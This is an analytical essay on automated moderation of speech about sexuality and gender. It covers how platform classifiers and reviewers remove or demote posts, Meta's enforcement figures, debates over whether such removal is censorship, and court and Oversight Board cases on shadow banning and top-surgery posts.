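# Algorithmic Censorship of Speech about Sexuality and Gender: Who Controls Automated Removal and Who Answers for It

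## How automated moderation works and who takes part

Automated moderation is the use of software to detect, restrict or remove posts and accounts on an online platform, with or without human review. Every large social network relies on it because users upload far more than any staff could review. On Facebook in the European Union, software carried out 19.3 million of the 23.8 million removals of unpaid posts between January and June 2025, or about 81%. Meta, Facebook's owner, published these figures in its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which EU law requires.

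Speech about sexuality and gender is hard to moderate automatically. Platforms forbid most nudity, sexual solicitation and hateful language, but the same words and images appear in sex education, medical advice, art and the ordinary conversation of gay and transgender people. A slur can be an attack or a name that a group has reclaimed. When the software misjudges such a post, the person who wrote it may lose an audience, an income or an account. It is then hard to determine who is responsible, because the platform wrote the rule, its engineers tuned the software, a contractor may have supplied the reviewer, and a government may have pressed for stricter enforcement.

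### One post through the system

Suppose a transgender man posts a photograph of his bare chest after surgery, with a caption about what the operation cost. The example is invented, but it follows the moderation steps that platforms describe.

Facebook first limits how fast an account can post or perform other actions, regardless of content. This stops many bots, but a single photograph passes this check.

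The next step is matching. Software turns the image into a hash, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint, and looks for the same or a very similar string in a database of files that the platform has already judged to break its rules. Kayyali (2025) explains in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* that this lets a platform recognise a file without storing the original. Facebook typically removes an exact or near-identical match. YouTube removes re-uploads of videos it has already reviewed and, where possible, records the copy under the same violation as the original. Matching works well on copies, but it repeats any mistake in the database and copes badly with small edits that change the meaning. Meta (2022) gives the example of a misleading health headline that becomes accurate when someone alters two words, a difference that is obvious to a person but leaves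 the two images almost identical to the software.

The photograph in the example is new, so it matches nothing and goes on to the classifiers. A classifier is a model that scores how likely a post is to break a rule. Engineers train it on examples that people have labelled. Some classifiers detect nudity in photographs, while others analyse text. At Meta, the classifier only makes the prediction, and a separate system then determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer.

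That second system acts when its score, which is an estimate, passes a threshold that someone at the company chose. If the thresholds are 0.95 for removal and 0.70 for review, the photograph disappears at once with a score of 0.96, joins a review queue with 0.80, and stays up unreviewed with 0.40. A lower threshold catches more violations but also more false positives, which are posts that the system treats as violations although they break no rule. Companies set different thresholds for different harms. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers that removed posts only at very high confidence and sent less certain cases to people, whereas a platform that detects child sexual abuse material is likely to remove it immediately, share the hash with other companies and freeze the account.

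If the photograph's score falls in the middle band, a large language model may assess it before any person does. Meta announced in January 2025 that it had begun using such models for a "second opinion" on some posts before acting. It also uses them to take posts out of the review queue when it is sure they break no rules, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta ranks the remaining posts by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule, so an obscure photograph with a middling score may wait a long time.

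The reviewer who opens the post may not read the language of the caption. Meta treats nudity as a "language agnostic" category, reasoning that such content generally contains no language, and sends it to a worldwide pool of around 4,600 reviewers. In this example, however, the caption explains the picture. The reviewer's decision goes back into the training data, so if reviewers regularly misjudge such pictures, the classifier could come to repeat the error.

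After making a decision, the platform notifies the user. YouTube, for example, emails the user the decision and the policy or law behind it. The user can then appeal to the platform. Facebook and Instagram users may also be able to appeal to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review some of its hardest decisions, and users in the EU can turn to an out-of-court dispute body or a judge. Facebook received about 2.25 million appeals against post removals in the EU in the first half of 2025 and restored about 786,000 posts. Under the nudity rule, it received 396,000 appeals and restored 218,000 posts, more than half. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so the share of appeals that succeed overstates the share of all removals that were wrong. The figures do show that Facebook wrongly removed hundreds of thousands of posts under this rule in half a year.

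### What a platform can do to a post or an account

Removal deletes a post for everyone. Suspension closes the whole account, temporarily or permanently, and also takes down its older posts. Facebook terminated 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the same six months, 97% of them automatically and nearly all under the broad category of "account integrity". An age restriction keeps the post online but hides it from minors, and usually from anyone who has not logged in.

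Other measures are harder for users to notice. A platform can reduce a post's reach, which Meta calls demotion, so that the post stays online but fewer people see it. Users often call this shadowbanning when the platform does not tell them. Facebook demoted about 497,000 posts in the EU for adult nudity and 196,000 for sexual solicitation or explicit language, all automatically. Meta says a demotion does not indicate that a post broke its Community Standards. A platform can also cut off a post's advertising income. Facebook did this 893,650 times, also all automatically, and the largest category it lists is "sexual or suggestive".

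A platform can block a post in one country and leave it visible elsewhere. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports over 27 million restrictions under local law on Facebook and Instagram worldwide in the second half of 2025. In a few countries, the law requires Meta to apply such blocks automatically and at scale.

Software's share of this work depends heavily on the rule. The table shows removals of unpaid posts on Facebook in the EU from January to June 2025, with shares calculated from Meta's counts.

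| Rule | Posts removed | Removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Sexual solicitation and explicit language | 0.65 million | 78% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.92 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.68 million | 11% |

Nudity has the second-highest automated share of the categories Meta lists, after spam. This is probably because software can detect bare skin in an image, while recognizing an insult or a threat depends on knowing who is speaking to whom. But whether the image is pornography, a medical record or a protest also depends on context, and under the nudity rule a person seldom considers that context before the post is removed.

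### Who takes part

Users start many cases by reporting content. In the EU, anyone can also notify a platform of content they believe is illegal. Facebook has people review all of these notices except duplicates.

Several teams inside the company share the work. A policy team writes the rules. In Inquirer's *With AI, Facebook can now proactively detect, remove harmful content*, a Facebook manager said its members came from academia, law enforcement, government and other fields. Engineers build general models that recognise images or understand text, and "integrity" teams turn those models into classifiers for particular rules. By Meta's count, over 15,000 reviewers work on Facebook and Instagram. Many work for outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one.

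Other companies have leverage over platforms without moderating posts themselves. Advertisers can withdraw their money if their brands appear beside sexual material, and Apple and Google can drop an app from their stores if they object to its content.

Governments order removals, pass laws that make platforms liable, and sometimes make informal requests. In the first half of 2025, EU authorities sent Facebook 1,965 orders against allegedly illegal content, compared with 23.8 million removals, but the count of orders excludes the effects of liability laws and informal requests. When Meta receives an order, it first checks the content against its own rules and removes it if it breaks them. If the content breaks only local law, Meta may block it in that country. Courts decide whether such orders and laws are valid and hear claims from users. Researchers and campaign groups look for patterns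 that no single user could see. In 2017, for example, such groups noticed that records of human rights abuses were disappearing from YouTube after Google began using machine learning against terrorist content.

The law behind many of these figures is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. It covers companies that carry or store other people's information for users in the EU, from internet providers to social networks, wherever the company is based. A host is not liable for illegal posts it does not know about, provided it acts promptly once it does know, and governments may not impose a general duty to monitor everything. Under the DSA's "due diligence" rules, companies must publish reports on their moderation, including the error rates of automated systems. Hosts must give users reasons when they restrict a post, and online platforms must also handle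 complaints. The heaviest duties fall on very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. As the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* sets out, these companies must also assess the risks of their services every year, undergo a yearly independent audit and open certain data to researchers. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The DSA leaves the definition of illegal speech to other EU law and to each member state.

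### From spam filters to language models

The earliest tools were spam filters and lists of forbidden words. File matching followed, with YouTube's Content ID for copyright in 2007 and Microsoft's PhotoDNA for child abuse images in 2009. In 2016 Microsoft, YouTube, Google and Facebook announced a shared hash database for terrorist content. These matching systems looked for copies of material a person had already judged.

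Classifiers, which can act on material that nobody has seen before, spread quickly from 2017, first to combat violent extremism. In 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate that AI had flagged 99% of the Islamic State and Al Qaeda content the company removed, before any person saw it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group that raised concerns at the time, recounts his testimony in a history of the subject.

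When the pandemic sent reviewers home in 2020, YouTube could either remove less or let software "cast a wider net", knowing that some harmless videos would be removed too. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose the wider net. Removals more than doubled in a quarter, to 11.4 million according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. Users appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so most of the mistakes probably stood. The same summer, two Facebook directors, King and Gotimer (2020), announced in *How We Review Content* that automated systems would now review content first for all types of violation, as they long had for spam. EFF had argued that the emergency measures should be temporary, but they became permanent.

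Meta scaled back automated removal in January 2025. Zuckerberg said that its filters had made too many mistakes, so they would concentrate on illegal and severe violations and need much higher confidence before removing anything. By December the company was publishing its "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave it as more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. It also set out a plan to move review to newer language models over the next few years.

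### Meta's announcement of March 2026

On March 19, 2026, Meta gave details of that plan. It said more advanced AI systems would take over more enforcement once they consistently performed better than existing methods. The company would rely less on outside vendors but keep the same rules.

Meta (2026) supported the change with results from early tests. The new systems caught twice as much content that broke the rule on adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. They also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught, and cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. They work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the earlier systems covered around 80 languages.

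The solicitation result matters most for speech about sexuality, but it is hard to interpret. Meta gave no absolute error rate, so a 60% fall could mean a drop from 20 mistakes in a hundred to 8, or from 5 to 2. Meta also did not state how many posts it tested or how results varied by language or user group. A system could improve on average and still do worse on posts by transgender people, and these figures would not show it. A companion page, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), refers to "specific accuracy benchmarks" that every model must meet before deployment, but does not give them.

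Meta reserves some work for people, such as writing policies, training and evaluating models, deciding when to report someone to the police, and making the final decision when a user appeals a disabled account. It does not list appeals against the removal of a single post among its examples, although users can still file them.

The change has been quick since then. In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's human review requests that year, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), which adds that human reviewers usually handle appeals. Meta aimed to exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which draws on the same Financial Times story.

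Nudity was among the first areas where the new models' effects appeared in published figures. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of the year attributes a fall in the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, to language models. Meta had announced in March that its next reports would also use AI to measure prevalence, so the two figures may not be fully comparable. Precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, a clear gain for Instagram since the previous autumn, but these are averages across all rules and all kinds of users.

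How appeals are handled is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that people who lost Facebook or Instagram accounts by mistake often found they could appeal only through more AI. This is in tension with Meta's assurance that people handle such appeals, but does not quite contradict it, because Meta promised that a person would make the final decision and did not say how much software a user must get through first.

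## What counts as censorship, from removal to reduced reach

People who lose a post or an account to a software error often call it censorship. Whether the word fits depends on the definition. Censorship can mean only the suppression of speech by the state, or it can include suppression by any body with power over what the public can say or see, such as a government, a church, a broadcaster or a very large social network.

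The narrow sense reflects a difference in power. A government can imprison a speaker and restrict speech anywhere in its territory, while someone banned from Instagram can still publish elsewhere. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free speech group, relies on this difference when it opposes laws that would control moderation. Yet FIRE's *Free Speech and Social Media* describes private censorship as "still censorship". FIRE thinks companies have a legal right to remove lawful opinions but usually should not use it.

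Many scholars prefer the wide sense. *The Politics of Algorithmic Censorship*, an overview of automated moderation and its regulation, links this preference to the concentration of power in a few multinational companies. The two senses are also hard to separate when a government acts through a company. Heldt (2019) asks in *Upload-Filters* whether voluntary codes of conduct, under which platforms agree to filter certain material, are a form of "policy laundering". No official has ordered the removal, but the company might not have acted on its own.

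### Cobbe's argument

Jennifer Cobbe (2020), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes a detailed case about private power in *Algorithmic Censorship by Social Platforms*, which the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published in its final form in 2021. By algorithmic censorship she means fully automated moderation that acts mainly as people post. She uses "censorship" descriptively and accepts that some of it is necessary and beneficial. Her argument has three premises:

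1. Software can examine everything people post or send, including private messages, whereas human reviewers see only a small part.
2. Software can look for forbidden speech and block it at once, whereas human moderation mostly waits for a user to complain.
3. The companies that run the software mainly pursue growth, profit and market position, and their rules reflect those aims.

Cobbe concludes that automation carries commercial priorities into the everyday conversations of billions of people and could give a few companies more control over private communication than any business has had before.

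Cobbe illustrates the second premise with copyright. Older digital locks on music and films checked only whether a file came with the right key, while YouTube's Content ID examines the video itself. She compares the locks to a customs officer who checks the paperwork and Content ID to one who opens the crate. A system like Content ID can apply a company's rule to every upload, and users can dispute the rule only afterwards.

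Cobbe supports the third premise with the example of Tumblr, a blogging site where many LGBT people had built communities. Apple removed Tumblr's app from its store, and in December 2018 Tumblr introduced an automated ban on adult content. According to press reports, the software also flagged innocent posts and seemed to affect LGBT users especially badly. Cobbe thinks this is likely when a company wants to appeal to the widest possible audience, because speech that makes mainstream audiences or advertisers uncomfortable often comes from minorities.

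Cobbe acknowledged that pervasive algorithmic censorship did not yet exist and that platforms still relied largely on user reports. Such censorship has since come closer to reality for public posts, at least on Facebook, where software has done the first review for every type of violation since 2020. There is less evidence about private messages.

### Filtering as prior restraint

A prior restraint stops speech before publication, as when a law requires newspapers to get an official's approval for articles. Courts are especially suspicious of such restraints, partly because the public never sees the suppressed text and so cannot judge whether the censor was right.

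Emma Llansó, then at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation in Washington, argued in a 2020 commentary that filters which check posts before publication raise the same problem, because everyone must submit every post for approval, including the great majority who have broken no rule. Better AI would reduce the number of mistakes, but even if a filter made none, people would still need automated approval to speak.

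*The digital prior restraints* (Vargas, 2025) examines the same argument under European human rights law. Copyright owners and governments fighting terrorism have pressed for upload filters, while civil society groups, academics and the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression have opposed them.

The comparison to prior restraint is strongest when a law compels the filtering, because the state is then responsible for the restraint. It is weaker when a company filters by choice, since a newspaper editor also reads letters before printing them. It does not cover posts that a classifier removes an hour after they appear, or posts that stay up but reach fewer people.

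### The reply that moderation is the company's own expression

The main legal defence of moderation compares platforms with editors, and the US Supreme Court largely adopted it for social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws that limited how large platforms could moderate. The Texas law forbade platforms to "censor" users because of their viewpoint, and defined the word broadly to include demonetising or "de-boosting" a post as well as removing it. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws under the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution.

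The Court set aside both appeal judgments and sent the cases back because neither lower court had examined everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless explained how the First Amendment applies to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. A company that selects and arranges other people's speech is engaged in expression, and the state may not override its choices to achieve a better balance of opinions. EFF notes that the ruling puts platforms in the same position as bookshops, art galleries and newspapers.

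In one of the precedents, from 1995, the Court held that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade in Boston admit a gay, lesbian and bisexual group. Kagan relied on that case to conclude that Texas could not stop platforms from deleting hate speech based on sexual orientation. On this reasoning, the same right would also protect a platform that chose to keep gay people's own posts out of its feed.

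This answers Cobbe's first premise only for public feeds. The Court left direct messages undecided, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that a service such as Facebook Messenger would need its own analysis. A private message between two people is not part of an edited collection that the company shapes, so it is hard to see what the company would express by blocking it.

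The answer to the second premise depends on how the software works. Barrett gave the example of staff who decide to remove posts on one side of a public health debate and build an algorithm to find them. She thought the First Amendment would protect that choice even if no person checked the individual deletions. She then asked whether any human has made an expressive choice when the owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model works out what that means. *Machine Manipulation*, a law review article, argues that a platform that hands its editorial discretion to AI gives up control and deserves less protection. The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* disagrees, arguing that algorithmic decisions are ultimately editorial and that regulating them means regulating speech. Meta's language models probably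 fall closer to Barrett's first example, because the company says people still write its policies, but they move toward her second as they do more of the work of interpreting vague rules.

The third premise, about commercial motives, makes little legal difference. Newspapers and cable companies also seek profit, and the Court has protected their editorial choices.

*Moody* also has limits as a precedent. Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* classes the Court's guiding principles as dicta, remarks that go beyond what it needed to decide the case. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* stresses how carefully the justices separated one platform function from another. More fundamentally, *Moody* restricts what an American legislature can do about private censorship. It does not show that Cobbe's description of such censorship is wrong, and a person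 can accept the ruling and still think, as FIRE does, that a company suppresses speech.

### The reply that unmoderated platforms also silence people

The other, practical reply is that if a platform removes nothing, abusive users can drive others away and so silence them without any censor. Cobbe largely accepts this, describing moderation as how platforms try to create a space where women, LGBT people, people of colour and disabled people can take part. FIRE, arguing against the Texas law, quotes EFF's warning that a flood of harassing comments could force some sites offline. Neither source measures how many people harassment silences, so the size of the effect remains uncertain here.

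This reply makes the first two premises seem less troubling. Software that checks every post can sometimes catch abuse before the victim reads it, whereas a system that waits for complaints requires the victim to read it first. The reply also complicates the third premise, because commercial motives can favour minorities. Advertisers dislike appearing beside abuse, and Cobbe herself lists suppressing harassment among the things platforms do for commercial reasons.

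However, Facebook's figures for the EU suggest that the need to curb harassment cannot justify much of the automation that affects sexual speech. Software makes nearly all the removals under the nudity rule but only a small share of those for bullying and harassment, and a photograph of a bare chest rarely drives anyone off a platform. Hostile users can also use moderation tools for abuse by organising campaigns to report sex workers and LGBTQ people in the hope of getting them banned.

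### Four cases

The table applies the two definitions to four simplified cases.

| Case | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|
| A law bans posts about same-sex relationships and a platform blocks them | Censorship | Censorship |
| A large platform's own rule forbids nudity | Not censorship, unless the state pressed for the rule | Censorship, though possibly justified |
| Software removes a drag performer's photograph by mistake | Not censorship, unless a legal duty led to the removal | Censorship in effect, although nobody chose to suppress this photograph |
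| A post stays online but the platform hides it from recommendations | Not censorship, unless the state asked for it | Depends on why the platform hid it |

The state ban is the easy case, because the order to suppress comes from a public authority and the platform merely carries it out.

Under the wide definition, whether a nudity rule counts as censorship depends on how much power the platform has. A small knitting forum can forbid nudity without much effect on public speech because its members can easily post elsewhere, but the same rule on Instagram determines whether an artist or a sex educator can reach most of their audience. Calling Instagram's rule censorship in Cobbe's descriptive sense still leaves open whether it is a good rule.

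If the platform allows drag and its classifier mistook the drag performer's costume for nudity, removing the photograph contradicts the company's own policy. The removal is therefore hard to defend as the company's expression, and someone who thinks censorship requires an intention to suppress would call it an accident. But although the company did not single out this performer, it chose the classifier's threshold knowing that some removals would be mistaken, much as YouTube did in 2020 when it cast a "wider net". Until someone restores the photograph, the effect on the performer is the same as a ban.

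Reduced reach is the hardest case to classify, because every feed has to put some posts below others and nobody can claim a right to the top place. Even people who define censorship broadly disagree about whether it counts. The Texas law counted lost visibility as censorship. Cobbe mostly treats downranking as a separate, milder power, since anyone who looks for the post can still find it.

A workable test for whether reduced reach counts as censorship is why the post ranks low. A platform restricts a post about gay parenting when it ranks the post low because it has classed it as unsuitable, but it has not suppressed the post in any useful sense if few users want to read it and it ranks low for that reason. American and European law both draw roughly this line. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court addressed feeds that apply a company's content standards and set aside those that respond only to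 users' behaviour. The DSA requires platforms to give reasons when they demote content they consider illegal or contrary to their terms.

Some cases are borderline. A recommender system may learn to recommend videos by gay creators less often because hostile viewers reacted badly to similar ones. The videos would lose their audience even though no rule forbids them.

### Evidence of reduced reach

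Gillespie (2022) argues in *Do Not Recommend* that researchers should treat reduced reach as part of content moderation, alongside removal. He based his account on company documents, technical papers and conversations with at least a dozen employees of five major platforms, because many technology companies are reluctant to give researchers access.

YouTube's Restricted Mode was an early example. This optional setting screens out videos that may be unsuitable for younger viewers, and schools and libraries often switch it on. In March 2017 creators noticed that it was also hiding ordinary LGBTQ videos, including coming-out stories, so a teenager looking for one on a school computer might not have found it. The following month YouTube said it had corrected a filtering error, which made 12 million more videos available in Restricted Mode, including hundreds of thousands with LGBTQ content. Because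 the error affected videos of all kinds, these totals do not establish that LGBTQ videos were more likely to be hidden than others.

In January 2025, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in her newsletter, User Mag, that Instagram had for months hidden posts with hashtags such as #gay, #lesbian and #trans from searches by users whose settings filtered out sensitive content. Teenagers had that setting by default. The posts stayed online, but the hashtag was enough to hide them from those searches, whatever the picture showed. Meta called the restriction a mistake and lifted it after Lorenz asked about it.

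Outsiders could check both of these cases by switching on Restricted Mode or searching for a hashtag. It is much harder to tell whether a platform has reduced the reach of a single account, because a video may also get few views if it is dull or posted at a bad time.

### The TikTok survey

For *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024) surveyed people in Britain who had posted on TikTok. They recruited respondents through Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys, and ran a second round of recruitment for LGBTQ+ users. Of the 827 people who completed the main survey, they kept the 627 who passed all three attention checks. Respondents reported whether TikTok had removed their content or, as far as they could tell, suppressed it, and which of 13 controversial topics they had posted about.

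After weighting to offset the extra LGBTQ+ recruitment, 12.8% of respondents said TikTok had removed something of theirs, and 14.1% believed it had suppressed something. Most reported neither. About half of those who reported suppression had no content removed. Respondents who reported suppression described it as most consistent, among the listed topics, for non-erotic sexual content such as sex education.

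The differences between groups do not form a simple pattern. Removal affected 22% of bisexual respondents and 11.5% of straight ones, but only two of the 44 gay respondents. Nonbinary people reported more removal and suppression than women, though only 24 respondents were nonbinary. The 20 transgender respondents did not differ significantly from everyone else on either measure, but with so few people the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Disabled respondents reported more of both, even after the researchers allowed for their posting more often on controversial topics.

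Straight men also reported many removals. The study's statistical model implies that their odds of having content removed were about twice those of straight women, and roughly equal to those of women and nonbinary people who were not straight. They may have lost different kinds of content, however. Half of the men who reported removals said the material included something that others might find offensive, and men's higher rate of removals of such material disappeared once the researchers accounted for how often they posted it.

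Ungless and colleagues conclude that marginalised users are more likely to lose content that is generally regarded as acceptable. Their survey supports this only weakly, because they did not examine the posts or have access to TikTok's records. It is better evidence of what users suspect than of what TikTok did. The questionnaire also used the word "censorship" and listed very low view counts as a sign of suppression, and the researchers acknowledge that the wording may have influenced the answers. They also warn against concluding that any group is unharmed because the survey found no evidence of harm.

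### Mekić v. X

A Dutch case shows what a court can establish when a platform has to answer. Danny Mekić, a doctoral candidate at Leiden University, paid for a premium account on X. In October 2023 he warned in a post that an EU proposal against child sexual abuse would lead to the scanning of hundreds of millions of people's chats. Other users then told him they could no longer find him. Leiden University (2025) calls this a shadow ban.

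X's system for detecting posts associated with child sexual exploitation had flagged Mekić's criticism of the proposal. His account disappeared from search suggestions, his posts from search results, and his messages from the timelines of people who did not follow him. X later decided that the post had broken no rule and lifted the restriction. It explained the cause to him only in January 2024, after he had sued.

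The Court of Amsterdam (2024) decided the case on 5 July, under a European procedure for small claims. X argued that Mekić had kept the main functions of his account and that its terms allowed it to restrict the service. The judge found that X had broken its contract. A term that lets a company change or stop a paid service for any reason is unfair to consumers, so X could not rely on it. Fighting child abuse images could justify intervention, but Mekić had posted none, and an automated flag did not change that.

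The judge also held that restricting a whole account counts as a restriction of visibility under the DSA, so the platform must explain it clearly. X's first email was a standard reply that did not mention a restriction. X cited the enormous number of posts it handles, but the judge answered that the law requires more of very large platforms.

Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*, calls the Amsterdam District Court's ruling in Mekić's case against X the first, to his knowledge, on shadow banning and the duty to give reasons under the DSA. He also calls it the first award of damages under that law, but the judge awarded the damages for breach of contract. They came to $1.87, the subscription fee for the days of restricted service. In the reasoning, the judge found that X had breached the DSA, but refused to formally declare this because Mekić by then knew why X had restricted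 him and had claimed no further harm. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, incorrectly suggests that the judge made the declaration. The judge did order X to give Mekić a proper point of contact or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000.

Mekić won more information in a parallel case under data protection law. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the court ordered X to explain the automated decision and disclose details of its "reputation scores" and of an internal record of actions taken on accounts, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. X appealed, and the two sides returned to court in March 2025. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that a court in Ghent, Belgium, also ruled against Meta over shadow banning because Meta had not told the user that an automated decision had been made or how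 it worked.

The American ruling in *Moody* protects a platform's choices about its feed against a state that wants to change them, whereas the Dutch judge treated reduced reach as a failure to provide a service the customer had paid for. Most people who use social media pay nothing, so the contract argument may help them less, but the DSA's duty to explain applies whether or not they have a subscription.

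### Self-censorship

Self-censorship occurs when people withhold or soften lawful speech because they expect a penalty for it. It leaves no removed post to count, and it can continue after a platform has corrected its mistake.

Several queer venues in Amsterdam feel forced to be more careful with some of their words after Meta restricted their accounts, according to *What's beyond the ban?* (2026) by Waag, an Amsterdam institute for technology and society. Caspar Pisters, who runs communications for Club Church, Sauna Nieuwezijds and Free Willie, told Waag that the accounts came back after two or three weeks and some press attention. Meta never gave a reason. Pisters refuses to guess which rule the venues might have broken, because he says guessing would accept that they had done something wrong.

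Waag goes further, saying that the community's vocabulary is narrowing and the venues are becoming harder to find. Waag campaigns for alternatives to the big platforms and spoke to one person about three venues, so this is better read as an account of how self-censorship starts than as a measure of how common it is. The lack of an explanation probably made the self-censorship worse, because a venue that does not know which phrase caused the trouble has reason to be cautious about everything instead of just avoiding that phrase.

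Cobbe cites research in which stricter moderation led users to hold back more. She suggests that minorities may fall into a "spiral of silence", in which people who think their views are unwelcome say less, making those views look rarer and discouraging others from voicing them. This could happen, she adds, even if they are wrong about what the software does.

The TikTok survey partly supports this. Nonbinary respondents believed more strongly than men that TikTok's algorithm censors posts about social justice, yet none of them reported having such a post removed. Beliefs about censorship evidently spread without direct experience of it. The survey included no question about whether those beliefs had changed what people posted, so it cannot show how much speech was lost this way.

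## How companies control what is removed

Several people and systems handle a post before a platform removes it, and the one that deletes it may have had little influence on the result. A better test of an actor's control is how much a different choice by that actor would have changed the outcome.

Courts use a similar "but for" test to decide whether one event caused another. By this test, more than one actor can control the same removal. If a policy team writes a broad rule and a reviewer applies it to a photograph, either could have kept the photograph up by choosing differently. Over many posts, control becomes a matter of degree. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 photographs in a day and would have removed only 600 with a higher threshold. Whoever set the threshold controlled 400 removals, while the other 600 depended on something else, such as the rule.

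The test gives an odd answer when either of two causes would have been enough. If software deletes a photograph that a reviewer would have deleted anyway, changing only one of those decisions would not have saved it, so neither seems to have mattered. In such cases it makes sense to ask who could have changed both decisions, and that is usually the company. Someone can also control what happens to a post without being legally responsible for it.

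### The points of choice

A company first writes the rules. Large platforms often have a public version for users and a longer set of instructions for reviewers. The instructions can forbid more than the public version.

The company also chooses the examples and labels that train its classifiers. A nudity classifier learns whatever the labellers counted as nudity. After the Oversight Board criticised the removal of a breast cancer post, Meta (2021) reported that it had refined its nudity detection to leave up more health and advocacy images. Meta's rules already allowed those images, so changing only the software affected what stayed online.

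The company sets the thresholds too, including any that determine which user reports the software closes before anyone reads them.

Companies also choose the penalty for breaking their rules. They can cover a nude photograph with a warning instead of deleting it, and they decide how many violations lead to a suspension. In 2024 Meta began letting some users erase their first "strike", or recorded violation, by completing an educational programme, although the post stayed down.

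Exceptions can protect certain kinds of content, such as pictures of breastfeeding, or certain users. Meta (2023) described a fixed list of accounts that received a second review mainly because they were advertisers, with temporary additions during busy sales seasons. The Oversight Board had asked Meta to let users apply for such protection under public criteria. Meta declined, according to its June 2026 status list, *Oversight Board recommendations*.

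Finally, a platform can extend a penalty from one account to others it considers linked. Meta, for example, disables accounts that people create to get around an earlier ban. Software may have to infer the link from signals such as shared contact details. One mistake can therefore close accounts that never published the offending post, which is a particular risk for someone who manages pages for several bars or charities.

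### Two posts about top surgery

An Oversight Board decision from January 2023 shows how these choices interact. A couple in the United States, both transgender and non-binary, shared an Instagram account. They were raising money for one partner's upcoming top surgery, which creates a flatter chest, because they had struggled to get insurance coverage. In a 2021 post, both were bare-chested with tape over their nipples. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo* notes that this post directed people to a fundraiser on Patreon, a subscription site. In a 2022 post, one of them covered their nipples with their hands, and the couple offered T-shirts for sale to help pay for the operation.

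The Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023) describes what happened to each post. Software first rated the 2021 post as unlikely to break a rule and closed a report about it without human review. Three users then reported it for pornography and self-harm, and reviewers cleared it. After a fourth user reported it, another reviewer removed it.

Software flagged the 2022 post twice, and reviewers cleared it both times. Two users reported it, and software closed both reports unread. Software then flagged the post a third time, and the next reviewer removed it. A nudity classifier had raised the second and third flags. The couple appealed both removals, but reviewers did not restore the posts. Meta restored them and called the removals errors only after the Board had selected the cases.

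Reviewers removed both posts for sexual solicitation, although a nudity classifier had flagged the second. Facebook had expanded its solicitation rule in 2018. A spokesperson said this was because reviewers had found it hard to tell sexual exploitation from people looking for partners (Out, 2018). Out also linked the rule change to Tumblr's ban on adult content, but the Daily Dot dated the change to mid-October, several weeks before Tumblr announced the ban.

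By the time of the Board's decision, the public rule defined implicit solicitation as an indirect offer of or request for sex, combined with a sexually suggestive element. The instructions for reviewers were much broader. A link to a social media profile or to a site such as Patreon could count as the offer, and the list of suggestive poses included bare female breasts covered by hands or objects. A post raising money for surgery and showing taped nipples could therefore seem to meet both conditions. Meta's nudity rule allowed topless pictures if the nipples were covered, so by covering theirs the couple complied with that rule but risked breaking the one on solicitation.

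Meta could not explain why the reviewers had removed the posts, but it admitted that some reviewers applied its instructions in an "overly-technical" way. The table shows the counterfactual test applied to each point of choice.

| Point of choice | What happened | Would another choice have kept the posts up? |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Reviewers' instructions treated ordinary links and covered breasts as signs of solicitation | Probably, for both posts |
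| Training examples | The nudity classifier flagged the 2022 post although the nipples were covered | Possibly, for the 2022 post |
| Threshold | The Board's decision gives no scores | Possibly, for the 2022 post |
| Penalty | Meta deleted the posts | Yes, if it had used an age limit or a warning |
| Exceptions | The nudity rule had an exception for transgender and non-binary people | Only if a similar exception had applied to solicitation |
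| Linked accounts | The Board reports no penalty on other accounts | Not relevant |

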